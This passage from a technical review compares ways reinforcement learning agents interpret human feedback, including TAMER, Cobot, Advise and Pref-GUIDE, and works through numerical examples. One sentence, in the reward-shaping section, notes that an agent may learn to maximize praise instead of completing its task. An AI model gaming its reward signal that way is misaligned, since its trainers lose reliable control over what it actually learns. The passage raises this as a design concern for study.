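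Measured error rates can make simulations more realistic, but they depend on the task. Loftin and colleagues, whose participants trained a virtual dog, estimated that people made mistakes in 8.5% of explicit judgements in the volunteer studies and 3.4% in one study with paid online workers. Cederborg and colleagues, who used Pac-Man, assumed 30% in their algorithm. It is much easier to see whether a dog ran towards a rat than whether a Pac-Man move was wise, so none of these figures is a safe default.

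*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review by Muslimani and Taylor of preference-learning algorithms published between 2012 and 2024. Fewer than half had been tested with people other than the authors. The 2026 paper's own study had only eight participants, but it found that people often gave different ratings to attempts that earned similar rewards, which would not have shown up in simulation.

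**Estimating reliability.** An agent can estimate each trainer's error rate as it learns, instead of assuming one. In Erskine and colleagues' method, the agent alternates between estimating which actions are best, giving more weight to reliable trainers, and re-estimating each trainer's reliability from how well their judgements fit those actions. It starts from what it has learned from the task reward.

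For example, suppose two trainers with an estimated reliability of 80% call a left turn "good", and a third with 60% calls it "bad". If the turn was as likely to be right as wrong beforehand, the odds that it is right are now

(0.8/0.2) × (0.8/0.2) × (0.4/0.6) ≈ 10.7

This is a probability of about 91%. The agent then lowers its estimate of the third trainer's reliability, so that trainer's next judgement counts for less. If the majority is wrong, the agent trusts the one correct trainer less, at least until experience with the task corrects the estimate. Erskine and colleagues tested the method on three games and a simulated blood-glucose control task, and the early results were promising. Their trainers were also simulated, so the results don't show whether the method can handle mistakes that real people share.

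*RAR^2* (2026) estimates reliability in the training of language models, where a judge checks each answer against a list of yes-or-no criteria. The method collects several verdicts on the same answer and ignores a criterion if the verdicts on it are too unstable. One verdict per answer isn't enough, because the system can't tell a real difference between answers from noise in the judging. If φ is the reliability of a single verdict, the reliability of the average of K verdicts is

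ρ = Kφ / (1 + (K − 1)φ)

With φ = 0.2, it takes four verdicts to reach a reliability of 0.5. But repetition can only reveal inconsistency, so a judge who makes the same mistake every time will look perfectly reliable.

A designer who can't measure a trainer's reliability can still limit the harm from bad advice. When Knox and Stone combine human feedback with a task reward, they gradually reduce β, the weight on the predicted feedback. If β falls by 10% after each game, it is 35% of its original value after ten games and 12% after twenty. The agent relies increasingly on the task reward, which can correct the trainer's mistakes if the agent keeps exploring. But good advice fades as quickly as bad advice, and an agent that learns only from judgements has no other signal to learn from.

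## The view that human feedback is a reward

The easiest way for an agent to learn from a trainer's judgements alone is to treat each judgement as a reward and run a standard reinforcement learning algorithm unchanged.

People who hold this view also hope that the agent will find better ways to act than its trainer knows, because a reward specifies what to achieve and leaves the agent to work out how. Suppose a trainer knows only the detour to the charging dock and rewards the robot whenever it arrives. If the robot explores enough, it will learn to turn left instead, because that gets it there faster and a discounted reward is worth more the sooner it comes. If the trainer had labelled every turn "correct" or "incorrect", a robot that followed the labels would have learned the detour.

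### Why a reward may outlast a policy

The best-known statement of this preference is in Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which deals with inferring a reward function from behaviour. It describes the reward function, rather than the policy, as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) calls this idea the presupposition behind the entire field of reinforcement learning.

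One of their test problems shows what "succinct" means here. An agent moves around a 128-by-128 grid divided into 64 blocks. Each block has a one in ten chance of carrying a reward, so about six numbers define the task. A policy for the same task has to specify one of four directions for each of the 16,384 squares.

Abbeel and Ng illustrate "transferable" with highway driving, where repeating an expert's exact path would not work because the traffic is different every time. This is a good argument against copying a path, but a policy that covers enough traffic situations could cope. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) attributes to Russell the stronger argument that even a slight change in the environment, such as in how often actions go wrong, can make a learned policy unusable. In the grid, 30% of moves go astray. If that rose to 60%, the best direction could change in many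 squares while the six rewards stayed the same.

The agent would still have to learn or plan again after such a change, and it would need the right reward to begin with. Ng and Russell found that many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere, for instance, makes every policy optimal. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm can perform about as well as an expert without recovering the expert's true reward, but this does not guarantee good performance elsewhere. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability* (2025) still describes transferability as the main strength of learning a reward, though it qualifies the claim with "ideally".

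A trainer who gives rewards directly spares the agent some of this guesswork and saves the designer from having to write the reward. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could state how much weight to give to following distance, speed and lane changes. But the transfer argument applies to human feedback only if the trainer rewards results. If the trainer rewards the left turn at the junction and someone then locks the hall, the stored +1 still favours turning left, just as a stored policy would.

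### How one "good" spreads

With reward shaping (R′ = R + Rʰ), praise for one move also raises the value of the moves that led to it.

Suppose the robot passes through rooms A, B and C on its way to the dock, and the trainer says "good" (+1) as it leaves C. To show the effect of praise alone, let the task reward be zero and all values start at zero, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. On the first run, the value of the move out of C rises to 0.5. On the second run, the target for the move out of B is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so its value rises to 0.225. The value of the move out of A first rises on the third run. The table compares a trainer who praises the last move on every run with one who praises it only on the first.

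| After run | Praise every run: A, B, C | Praise once: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0.50 | 0, 0, 0.50 |
| 2 | 0, 0.23, 0.75 | 0, 0.23, 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.10, 0.45, 0.88 | 0.10, 0.23, 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.25, 0.62, 0.94 | 0.15, 0.17, 0.06 |
| Long run | 0.81, 0.90, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

If the trainer keeps praising the last move, the robot learns values that lead it towards C from further and further away. The trainer doesn't need to judge any earlier move. A myopic agent (γ = 0) would learn nothing about A or B from this trainer.

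If the trainer says "good" only once, the praise still raises the value of earlier moves, but the robot counts each later silence as a reward of zero. After four runs, the praised move has the lowest value of the three.

In an actor-critic agent, silence can do more damage. Najar and Chetouani give the standard update, in which the agent computes an error

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and uses it to adjust both the critic's value estimate V and the actor's preference for the move. Suppose the critic has learned to expect praise for leaving C, so V(C) = 1. Another "good" gives δ = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and nothing changes. Silence gives δ = −1, the same error that a punishment of −1 would have caused before the critic expected anything.

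The agent may also learn to maximize praise instead of completing the task, unless the designer restricts the form of the added reward, as in potential-based shaping.

### Cobot

Cobot, the chat-room agent that treated silence as zero reward, learned from rewards given by several hundred people. It ran in LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world that Pavel Curtis founded at Xerox PARC in 1990. LambdaMOO is laid out as a mansion, where users in the same room talk by typing and use verbs such as "hug" and "comfort" on each other. Cobot was mostly in the Living Room, usually with five to twenty users.

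At first it spoke only when someone addressed it, often to report statistics about who interacted with whom. In May 2000, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, in *Cobot* (2001), let it act on its own initiative. They expected hand-written rules about when to speak to be inaccurate and soon out of date, so they left this to the users' approval. Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions:

- stay silent
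- propose sports as a topic, propose politics, or quote a sentence from the sports or the politics section of the *Boston Globe* (four actions)
- start a "roll call", a word game in which users join in if they agree with a phrase, using either a noun or a verb phrase from the recent conversation (two actions)
- comment on the state of the room, for example "It sure is quiet"
- introduce two users whom it had never seen interact

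Users could type "reward" or "punish" at any time. Verbs that people already used to show approval or disapproval, such as "hug" and "spank", also counted as feedback but had less weight. Cobot credited each signal to the last action it had chosen on its own initiative, and the learning algorithm passed the credit back to earlier actions. This added noise because some users were reacting to one of Cobot's replies instead.

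In *Cobot in LambdaMOO*, Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006) gave each user a separate learner, and Cobot acted on a mixture of the policies for whoever was present. They expected a few people to do much of the training and did not want those few to dictate Cobot's behaviour towards everyone else. They also had fewer than 700 training examples a month, too few for one learner to work out the effect of each of about 250 users being in the room.

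In five months, Cobot took 63,123 actions of its own and received feedback on 3,171 of them, or about 5%. The feedback came from 254 users, of whom 218 responded to 20 actions or fewer and 15 responded to 50 or more. One user, "User M", responded to 594.

For most users, Cobot learned almost no preference among its nine actions. For User M, however, it learned a policy that chose roll calls 99% of the time, and its behaviour shifted strongly towards roll calls when M was in the room. User S, who had responded to only 69 actions, preferred comments on the room. Cobot's policy for S chose these 38% of the time, compared with 11% for random choice.

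A few preferences depended on the situation. User O disliked roll calls when there had already been several. User P followed Cobot to its home, where it was usually alone, and seemed to want different behaviour there.

Over the five months, Cobot's average reward fell, which in most reinforcement learning experiments would mean that the agent was getting worse. But the amount of feedback, positive and negative combined, also fell, so users had not simply switched from praise to punishment. Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that LambdaMOO users valued novelty, so a feature they enjoyed at first could later annoy them. The second is that once Cobot behaved as a user wished, that user saw little need to keep rewarding it or to punish an occasional mistake. Users M and S both gave less feedback over time even though Cobot had learned their preferences, which fits the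 second explanation, although boredom could have caused the same decline.

Cobot is good evidence that a standard algorithm can learn real preferences from human reward, but weaker evidence that crediting earlier actions for later praise helps. The user M wanted roll calls in any situation, and Cobot's actions came minutes apart and probably had little effect on the rewards for later actions. An agent that averaged the feedback for each of the nine actions might have learned the same preference.

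### Training a prosthetic arm

The movements of an artificial arm depend much more on one another, since each starts where the last ended. In *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues used human reward to train a controller for a simulated arm with a moving elbow and wrist. They wanted amputees to be able to adapt their own prostheses without a technician.

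The controller received muscle signals recorded from an able-bodied person, who reached out, relaxed or pulled back at ten-second intervals. It set a speed for each joint every 5 milliseconds. The trainer watched the arm on a screen, with the target position overlaid, and could press one key for +0.5 or another for −0.5. To make the task easier, the researchers trained each joint separately before combining them.

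Another controller learned from a written reward of +1 when both joints were within 0.1 radians of their targets and −0.5 otherwise. It learned for 750,000 steps. The human-trained controller learned for 300,000, which took less than ten minutes of the trainer's time. Both controllers kept the arm on target for most of the evaluation, including on muscle signals from a different day. The result is promising, but all the muscle signals came from one person and the arm was simulated.

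The controller made 200 choices a second, so no trainer could have judged or dictated each one. The trainer reacted to the arm's position, and the controller found suitable speeds by itself. It learned to move in short bursts from one position to the next and stay still in between. This supports the claim that a reward can specify the goal and leave the method to the agent, at least over short periods. With a discount factor of 0.99, the controller's effective horizon was only about half a second.

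The trainer's standards also affected the result. When the arm settled slightly to one side of the target, the researchers attributed this mostly to what the trainer had chosen to reward.

Pilarski and colleagues also expected the controller to adapt if the user's wishes changed. The controller picks each speed at random from a range around an average, and the range widens when the critic's predictions become less accurate, so it should explore again if the user starts rewarding a different movement. But an inconsistent trainer also makes the critic's predictions less accurate, and the extra exploration can then spoil a good policy. Freezing the controller after training would prevent this, but the arm would no longer adapt. The researchers preferred to find a way to keep the reward consistent when the person gives less feedback. In language model training, a reward model fitted to human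 comparisons now does a similar job.

### Adding human reward to task reward

In *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback*, Mathewson and Pilarski (2017) added human reward to a task reward at every step. A simulated robot had to match the movement of its left elbow to that of its right. The task reward was +1 when the two angles were close enough, and otherwise a penalty that grew with the error. The 13 participants' key presses added +1 or −0.5.

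The researchers chose these values to match the range of the task penalties, so that neither source would dominate. But the task gave rewards more often. The robot updated about 33 times a second, so keeping its elbow on target for one second earned about 33 points from the task, whereas a key press added about 1. A single press therefore had little effect, whether it was correct or mistaken. Making each press worth more increases both the help from correct presses and the harm from mistaken ones.

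Participants gave less feedback when they also had to control the robot with their muscles, although the quality of their control did not drop significantly. The robot's reward function thus depended on how busy the trainer was. Mathewson and Pilarski had compared human reward, task reward and the sum of the two in 2016, and concluded only that human feedback may bring some benefit.

### A trainer who behaves like a function

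Writing human feedback as Rʰ(s, a) assumes that it depends only on the state and the action. The trainer may make random mistakes, but the same action in the same state should earn the same reward on average, no matter how many times the agent has taken it or how skilled the agent has become.

A written reward rule meets this condition automatically, but Isbell and colleagues acknowledged that Cobot's users had no "fixed, consistent reward function". Similarly, a satisfied trainer who stops praising the robot unintentionally teaches it that the route to the dock no longer brings reward.

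The size of each reward also matters, because the agent adds them up. If a trainer says "good" after each of three small steps and again when the robot reaches the dock, the three steps together count for up to three times as much as reaching it. The trainer may have meant only that each step was correct. Thomaz and Breazeal studied what people mean by such rewards in Sophie's Kitchen, a game in which volunteers trained a virtual cook.

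## The view that feedback is a verdict on a single action

If a trainer's "good" means only that the last step was correct, the agent has no reason to add it to later praise. Knox and Stone built TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) on this reading. A TAMER agent learns to predict how the trainer would judge each available action, then takes the one it predicts the trainer would rate highest, rather than trying to collect as much praise as possible over time.

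### Why one judgement can be enough

A person watching a game of checkers can foresee that a move will lose and disapprove of it before the game ends. Knox and Stone therefore assume that the trainer has already taken an action's long-term effects into account. If the agent also added the discounted value of later praise, it would count those effects twice.

This assumption turns the problem into supervised learning, in which a program learns to predict labels from examples. Each judged action is an example, and the trainer's number is its label.

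The agent has to predict the trainer's judgements of actions rather than situations. When Knox and colleagues tried a model that used only the state, the agent learned almost nothing. Suppose a robot can be in 100 places and move in four directions. With a model of states alone, the trainer's judgements would have to rank all 100 places correctly, and the robot would also have to predict where each move leads. With a model of actions, the judgements only have to rate the best of the four moves highest in each place.

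TAMER also assumes that the trainer is reacting to something the agent has just done. Knox and colleagues give a counterexample in which a dog stares at a cupcake and its owner shouts "No!" The owner doesn't mind the staring, but a TAMER agent in the dog's place would learn that staring was wrong.

### One pass through the algorithm

TAMER repeats the same loop at every time step. In the version that Knox and Stone published in 2009, the agent does the following:

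1. It reads h, the feedback the trainer has given since the previous step.
2. If h is not zero, it subtracts its prediction for the previous action from h and adjusts the model to reduce this error. If h is zero, it leaves the model alone.
3. It observes the new state and predicts the feedback for every available action.
4. It takes the action with the highest prediction, stores a description of it and waits for the next step.

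When the agent acts too fast for a person to judge each action, it spreads the person's feedback over several recent actions before updating the model.

A Tetris board has 200 cells, so it has far too many possible arrangements for the agent to store a prediction for each one. Knox and Stone's agent instead describes a placement by how it changes 22 features of the board. These include the height of the tallest column and the number of holes, which are empty cells with a block somewhere above them. The prediction is a weighted sum of the changes:

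Ĥ = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₂₂f₂₂

After a judgement, the agent adjusts each weight in proportion to the error and to the feature's change:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + α(h − Ĥ)fᵢ

Suppose all the weights start at zero and α = 0.1. The agent places a piece that creates two holes and makes the tallest column one cell taller, and the trainer presses the key for "bad" (h = −1). The prediction was 0, so the error is −1. If we ignore the other 20 features, the weight for holes becomes −0.2 and the weight for height −0.1.

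For the next piece, the agent compares two placements that the trainer has never judged. The first adds one hole, and the second makes the tallest column one cell taller. The agent predicts −0.2 for the first and −0.1 for the second, so it chooses the second.

### How a greedy agent explores

A Q-learning agent usually makes some random moves so that it doesn't miss a better action. Knox and Stone's TAMER agents always took the action with the highest predicted feedback, and this was enough in both of their test tasks. The trainer makes the agent explore by giving an action negative feedback, which lowers the prediction for that action until another action's prediction is higher.

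For example, the robot might reach a junction where it can go left, right or straight on, with a separate prediction for each that starts at zero. It breaks the tie at random and turns right. With α = 0.1, one "bad" lowers the prediction for right to −0.1, so next time the robot goes left or straight on.

Early praise can delay this. If the trainer says "good" to the right turn ten times before noticing that left is shorter, the prediction for right reaches 0.65. The trainer then has to say "bad" five times to bring the prediction below zero. A trainer who never notices the shorter route will never push the robot to try it. Knox and Stone acknowledge that the agent needs another way to explore when the trainer doesn't know about an action or can't tell how good it is.

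### Where reward and policy coincide

Q-learning becomes the same method if the trainer's feedback is the only reward and γ = 0. The target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), shrinks to h, and the update becomes

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[h − Q(s, a)]

This is TAMER's update for a model that stores a separate prediction for each action in each state. The learned number is a predicted reward. It is also an action value, because no later reward counts towards the total, and a preference, because the agent takes the action with the highest number.

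Suppose the robot predicts feedback of 0.8 for turning left and 0.3 for turning right. If it treats these numbers as rewards and γ = 0, the action values are also 0.8 and 0.3. If it uses them as preferences in a softmax, it turns left 62% of the time. Left ranks above right in both cases, so a greedy agent turns left whether the designer calls the feedback a reward or information about the policy.

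Knox and Stone wrote in 2009 that a reinforcement learning algorithm might be able to use the trainer's feedback function H as its reward, but that this would waste computation because H "already defines a policy". *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies TAMER among methods that replace the reward, while *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents it as an early method related to the reward models used in language model training.

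The distinction returns when γ is above zero. Suppose the right turn is followed by one more move with a predicted reward of 0.8, and the left turn by nothing. With γ = 0.9, turning right is worth 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.02, and turning left is still worth 0.8. An agent that maximises total praise now turns right, although the trainer prefers the left turn.

Knox and Stone (2014) pointed out in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that earlier systems that treated feedback as reward discounted future reward fairly heavily. Designers who write their own reward functions rarely set the discount factor γ below 0.9, but Cobot used 0.7 and Sophie's Kitchen used 0.75. At 0.7, praise that comes three actions later counts for about a third of its value. Pilarski and colleagues' prosthetic arm used 0.99, but each of its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so it also discounted heavily in real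 time.

Setting γ to zero makes learning easier for the agent but gives the trainer more work. The model can store which action is right in each state, but not the goal of the task, so the trainer has to "micromanage", as Knox and Stone put it. In their 30-square grid, the shortest path to the goal takes 19 moves, and a TAMER agent has to learn the right move at every square on that path. An agent that planned ahead could instead use a rule that gives −1 for every move except the one that reaches the goal. Human trainers may not give rewards that suit such an agent, and Knox and Stone went on to test whether they do.

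### Tetris and Mountain Car

Of the nine people who trained the Tetris agents, five knew a lot about artificial intelligence and four had no background in computer science. Each had two practice runs before training the agent that counted towards the average of 66 lines cleared by the third game. Knox and Stone also tried SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning that updates towards the value of the action it actually takes next. It cleared only about 30 lines per game after hundreds of games. The programs that eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines used policy search, which tests whole policies and keeps the changes that score well.

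Some of those much stronger programs used the same kind of weighted sum as TAMER, so a weighted sum can evidently represent an excellent policy. Knox and Stone suspected it might still be too simple to predict a trainer's feedback. To play well, the agent only needs to rank the best placement first, but TAMER has to predict the value of the trainer's feedback for every placement.

In Mountain Car, 19 people each trained three agents for 20 attempts. The first agent was for practice. Knox and Stone compared the others with two SARSA agents, one tuned to do well over 3 attempts and the other over 20.

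On average, the TAMER agents beat the SARSA agent tuned for 3 attempts throughout the 20 attempts. They beat the SARSA agent tuned for 20 attempts during the first five attempts and performed about as well as it did after that. Over all 20 attempts, the TAMER agents spent less total time reaching the goal than either SARSA agent. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other 15.

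Counting attempts leaves out some of the effort on both sides. The trainers had a practice run, and the SARSA agents' settings were adjusted and tested at least fifty times. The trainer also mattered. Agents trained by the best five people consistently beat both SARSA agents, but those trained by the worst five did somewhat worse than the SARSA agent tuned for 20 attempts.

Knox and Stone described human feedback as rich in information but flawed, and task reward as flawless but poor in information. This difference would explain why TAMER agents learned quickly and then stopped improving, while some autonomous learners later overtook them. In Tetris, though, the algorithm may have limited the agents more than the trainers' mistakes did.

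### Agreeing on what the robot is doing

*Training a Robot via Human Feedback* applied the same method to Nexi, a wheeled robot. It sensed the distance and direction of an object that the trainer could move, and it could turn left, turn right, go forward or stay still. Knox was the only trainer and taught it five behaviours, pressing one button on a remote control to approve and another to disapprove.

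Nexi learned to approach the object in 27 minutes of active training. The other four behaviours, which included stopping at a conversational distance and turning away from the object, each took less than 10 minutes. The quickest to train, at just under 5 minutes, was a "toy tantrum", in which the robot turned from side to side unless the object was in front of it. These times may not be typical, because Knox, the trainer, had also designed the algorithm.

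Most of the failed sessions came from a mismatch between what Knox saw and what the robot registered. When the object moved out of range of the tracking cameras, the robot kept acting on the object's last known position. Knox judged the robot's response to the object's real position, so the robot attached the judgement to the wrong state. An alarm that sounded whenever the cameras lost the object fixed this.

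The robot also took some time to visibly change its movement, so a judgement could be attached to the wrong action. The researchers made each action last at least 1.5 seconds to give the trainer time to see it and respond.

### Deep TAMER

The Tetris and Nexi agents relied on features that researchers had chosen by hand. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced the simple model with a neural network that could learn from images. They tested it on the Atari game *Bowling*, in which the player positions the ball, releases it and can make it curve once.

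The agent received the two most recent screens, or 51,200 pixel values. Learning to interpret them from a trainer's feedback alone would have taken far too long. The researchers therefore trained the first part of the network beforehand, without human feedback, to compress the screens into 100 numbers from which another network could reconstruct them. Only the remaining layers had to learn from the trainer's feedback.

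The agent also reused old feedback. It stored every judgement, typically about 1,000 in a 15-minute session, and updated its model on samples from this collection every 10 time steps. A new judgement arrived only about every 25 time steps.

Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes, after a 10-minute practice session. The agents' average score passed the trainers' average after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's by the end. Six of the nine agents played better than their trainers. The original TAMER failed to learn a useful policy from the same images, as did two leading deep reinforcement learning algorithms given the same 15 minutes.

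This is good evidence that people can teach a skill beyond their own level. The standard was modest, though, because each trainer had played only two games before the scores were averaged. *Bowling* also suits this kind of teaching because a trainer sees the result of each ball within seconds.

### Recent systems with live feedback

Later work in this line has moved back towards treating feedback as reward. In *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), 50 people with no knowledge of the algorithm rated an agent continuously by moving a mouse pointer up and down a scale. GUIDE adds this rating to the task reward at each step, because feedback treated as an action value, as in Deep TAMER, is hard to combine with a task reward.

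With 10 minutes of feedback, GUIDE improved the success rate by up to 30% over the same kind of learning without a trainer. GUIDE also trained a network to imitate each trainer's ratings so that learning could continue after the trainer left. This relies on the assumption that a trainer's rating depends only on the state and the action.

Ji and Chen (2025) report in *Pref-GUIDE* that this assumption often fails. They re-examined the ratings from the same 50 people and found that nearly identical behaviour could receive very different ratings at different times. They think trainers reward exploration at first and later expect the agent to head for the goal.

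Their method keeps only the order of ratings given close together. Suppose a trainer early on gives 0.3 for standing still and 0.6 for exploring, then later gives −0.2 for exploring and 0.5 for approaching the treasure. Averaging gives exploring 0.2, below standing still. Comparing only ratings from the same period correctly ranks approaching the treasure first, exploring second and standing still last.

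Pref-GUIDE compares every pair of clips within a five-second window, so 10 ratings yield 45 comparisons. It treats two clips as equal if their ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale. These comparisons train a reward model, which guides the agent once the trainer has left.

This method beat GUIDE in all three test games when it used feedback from the 15 people who scored highest on a set of cognitive tests. With feedback from all 50 people, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in one game, a treasure hunt. A second version, in which the 50 reward models vote on each comparison, performed best overall and beat a detailed reward function written by experts in both games that had one. The results suggest that a live rating is more reliable as a comparison with other recent behaviour than as a fixed score, at least when the agent has to keep learning without its trainer.

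Researchers are also testing other ways to collect live judgements. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) takes feedback from changes in blood flow in a person's brain, so the person doesn't have to speak or move. Blood flow responds to brain activity over several seconds, so it's harder to tell which action the person was reacting to.

In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) used a virtual-reality experiment to test when to collect judgements. Some participants rated a robot's movements near them when the system asked, and others whenever they chose. Unprompted feedback more closely matched how safe people felt. This supports TAMER's practice of letting the trainer decide when to respond, although the experiment compared the quality of the feedback, not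 how well a robot learns from it. Larger tests with robots are still uncommon. The paper's review of 20 studies from 2020 to 2025 lists ten with fewer than 25 participants and only five larger ones.

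## The view that feedback is information about the policy

A TAMER agent predicts how strongly the trainer will approve of each action. But if the trainer only wants to show the agent what to do, the agent can instead infer the policy directly from the feedback. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, the central theoretical contribution of this research is the recognition that human feedback is not an ordinary reward.

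Researchers have developed this idea in two ways. Griffith and colleagues treat a judgement as a label that marks an action as right or wrong in a given state. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) treats it as a comparison between the action and what the agent usually does. The difference matters most when the agent improves, because comparisons with its old behaviour then go out of date, even though correct labels remain correct.

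### How Advise turns labels into a policy

Griffith and colleagues' algorithm, Advise, assumes that the trainer knows the right action but that some labels are wrong, for example because the trainer hit the wrong key. The *consistency* C is the probability that a label agrees with the policy the trainer has in mind.

Suppose the trainer has called an action "right" r times and "wrong" w times. If the action is optimal, each "right" had probability C and each "wrong" had probability 1 − C. If it isn't, these probabilities swap:

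P(labels | optimal) ∝ Cʳ(1 − C)ʷ

P(labels | not optimal) ∝ (1 − C)ʳCʷ

The ratio of the two is (C/(1 − C)) raised to the power r − w. Only the difference between the counts matters, so seven "right"s and five "wrong"s are worth the same as two "right"s. Griffith and colleagues write this difference as Δ. If the action was as likely to be optimal as not before any feedback, Bayes' rule gives

P(optimal) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

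With C = 0.8, an action with Δ = 2 has a 94% chance of being optimal, and an action with Δ = −1 has a 20% chance.

This formula allows several actions in a state to be optimal. Advise goes further and assumes that the trainer has only one in mind. A label on one action is then also evidence about the others, and the feedback policy becomes

π_F(s, a) ∝ C^Δ(s, a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ for the other actions)

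Suppose the robot at the junction can turn left, with Δ = 2, or right, with Δ = −1. The score for left is 0.8² × 0.2⁻¹ = 3.2, and the score for right is 0.8⁻¹ × 0.2² = 0.05. Dividing each by their sum gives left a probability of 98.5%. This is higher than 94% because the "wrong" for turning right now also counts in favour of turning left.

The agent then multiplies this policy by the one it learned from its own experience of the task. If its own policy gives left a probability of 0.3 and right 0.7, the products are about 0.295 and 0.011. After rescaling, left has a probability of 0.965, so three net labels outweigh a moderate preference for the right turn.

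Multiplying probabilities is the correct way to combine two sources with independent errors, but only if each source's probabilities reflect its uncertainty. Ordinary Q-learning stores one estimate per action and no measure of uncertainty. Griffith and colleagues therefore used Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a probability distribution for each action's value. The agent repeatedly draws a value for every action from these distributions and records which action's value is highest. If moving left has the highest value in 30% of the draws, its probability is 0.3.

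Early in training these distributions are wide, so a few labels can decide the action. As the agent gains experience, its own policy becomes more definite and the labels have less influence. The designer therefore doesn't need to set a schedule for fading out the feedback, whereas Knox and Stone had to set one with β. In practice, the distributions in Bayesian Q-learning narrowed too quickly, and the researchers had to tune an extra exploration setting by hand.

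Advise resembles Knox and Stone's method in how it influences the choice of action. For the actions in one state, its feedback policy is proportional to (C/(1 − C))^Δ, which is a softmax over the label counts. If the agent's own policy were also a softmax, multiplying the two would have the same effect as adding ln(C/(1 − C)) to an action's value for each net "right" label, or 1.39 when C = 0.8. Knox and Stone's Q + βĤ also adds a bonus when the agent chooses an action, but the designer sets its size, whereas Advise calculates it from the trainer's reliability.

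### What happens when C is wrong

An agent that misjudges C gives the labels the wrong weight. The table shows the probability of turning left in the example above, where Δ is 2 for left and −1 for right.

| Assumed C | Feedback policy alone | Combined with the agent's own 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.646 | 0.439 |
| 0.8 | 0.985 | 0.965 |
| 0.95 | 0.9999 | 0.9997 |

At 0.55, the agent still prefers to turn right, and at 0.95 its own experience hardly matters.

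Griffith and colleagues tested this with a simulated trainer that labelled half of the agent's actions and was right 80% of the time. When the agent assumed a C of 0.55, it learned about as slowly as it would have without feedback. Assuming a C of 1 sped up learning in both test games. But the researchers warn that overestimating C can leave the agent stuck with a bad policy, especially when labels are rare, because there may be too few later labels to correct an early mistake.

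C also can't describe errors that repeat. If a trainer with C = 0.8 gives an action ten more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the calculated odds that the action is optimal are about a million to one, even if the trainer is only repeating a single belief.

The assumption that only one action is optimal doesn't hold in many tasks, but this causes less trouble for the agent's choices, since an agent that chooses one of two equally good routes loses nothing. To make the assumption hold in their experiments, Griffith and colleagues gave a small penalty to every optimal action except one. They also assumed that each label referred to the action just performed, and left delayed reactions for later work.

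Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, removed the need to know C. Like Erskine and colleagues' method, theirs alternates between estimating which action is best and estimating the trainer's reliability. Suppose the trainer has called the left turn "right" eight times and "wrong" twice, and the agent puts the probability that left is best at 90%. The expected share of correct labels is then

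C = (0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2) / 10 = 0.74

In a small Pac-Man game with eight simulated trainers, whose consistency (C) ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, the agent's estimates of C approached the true values for all eight. A trainer who was right 20% of the time was about as useful as one who was right 80% of the time, because the agent learned to reverse the labels. When the agent instead assumed a C of 0.8 for every trainer, the unreliable ones severely harmed its performance.

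This method depends on having a task reward. If there are two actions and the agent has only the trainer's labels, "left is best and the trainer is usually correct" explains the data exactly as well as "right is best and the trainer is usually incorrect". To tell these apart, the agent needs some experience of the task or a prior belief that trainers are mostly reliable.

In later work from the same group, Erskine and colleagues found that an agent given the correct C still did better than one that estimated it. Their agent requested feedback on the actions whose probability of being best was closest to chance (one in four when there are four actions). On the blood-glucose task, a simulated adult's glucose stayed in the healthy range 61% of the time without feedback, 80% with feedback on randomly chosen actions and 89% with feedback on the most uncertain ones.

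Choosing the questions made almost no difference in Taxi, a game with many good routes, but helped more in mazes where the agent had to pass through particular gates. Erskine and colleagues suggest that in an open task, an agent may be uncertain only because several actions are equally good, so it learns little by asking which one is right.

### Learning from a trainer's habits

Advise ignores a trainer's silence. Loftin's group had a reason to use that silence, because volunteers in their studies often rewarded correct actions without punishing incorrect ones. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014), Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues sorted trainers into four groups according to whether they responded to more than half of the correct actions and whether they responded to more than half of the incorrect ones. Their later article added data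 from paid online workers.

| Trainer's habit | Volunteers (227 sessions) | Paid workers, first three studies (519 sessions) |
|---|---|---|
| Usually rewards and punishes | 93 | 446 |
| Usually rewards, rarely punishes | 125 | 59 |
| Usually punishes, rarely rewards | 6 | 4 |
| Rarely does either | 3 | 10 |

The researchers recruited many of the volunteers from dog-training forums, and in the first volunteer study, people with more dog-training experience were more likely to rely on rewards. Silence was therefore a useful signal from over half of the volunteers but from far fewer of the paid workers.

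Loftin and colleagues call their basic algorithm SABL, for strategy-aware Bayesian learning. It starts by giving every action in a state the same probability of being correct. After each episode, it multiplies each action's probability by the chance that the trainer would have responded as they did if that action were correct, then rescales the probabilities so they sum to one.

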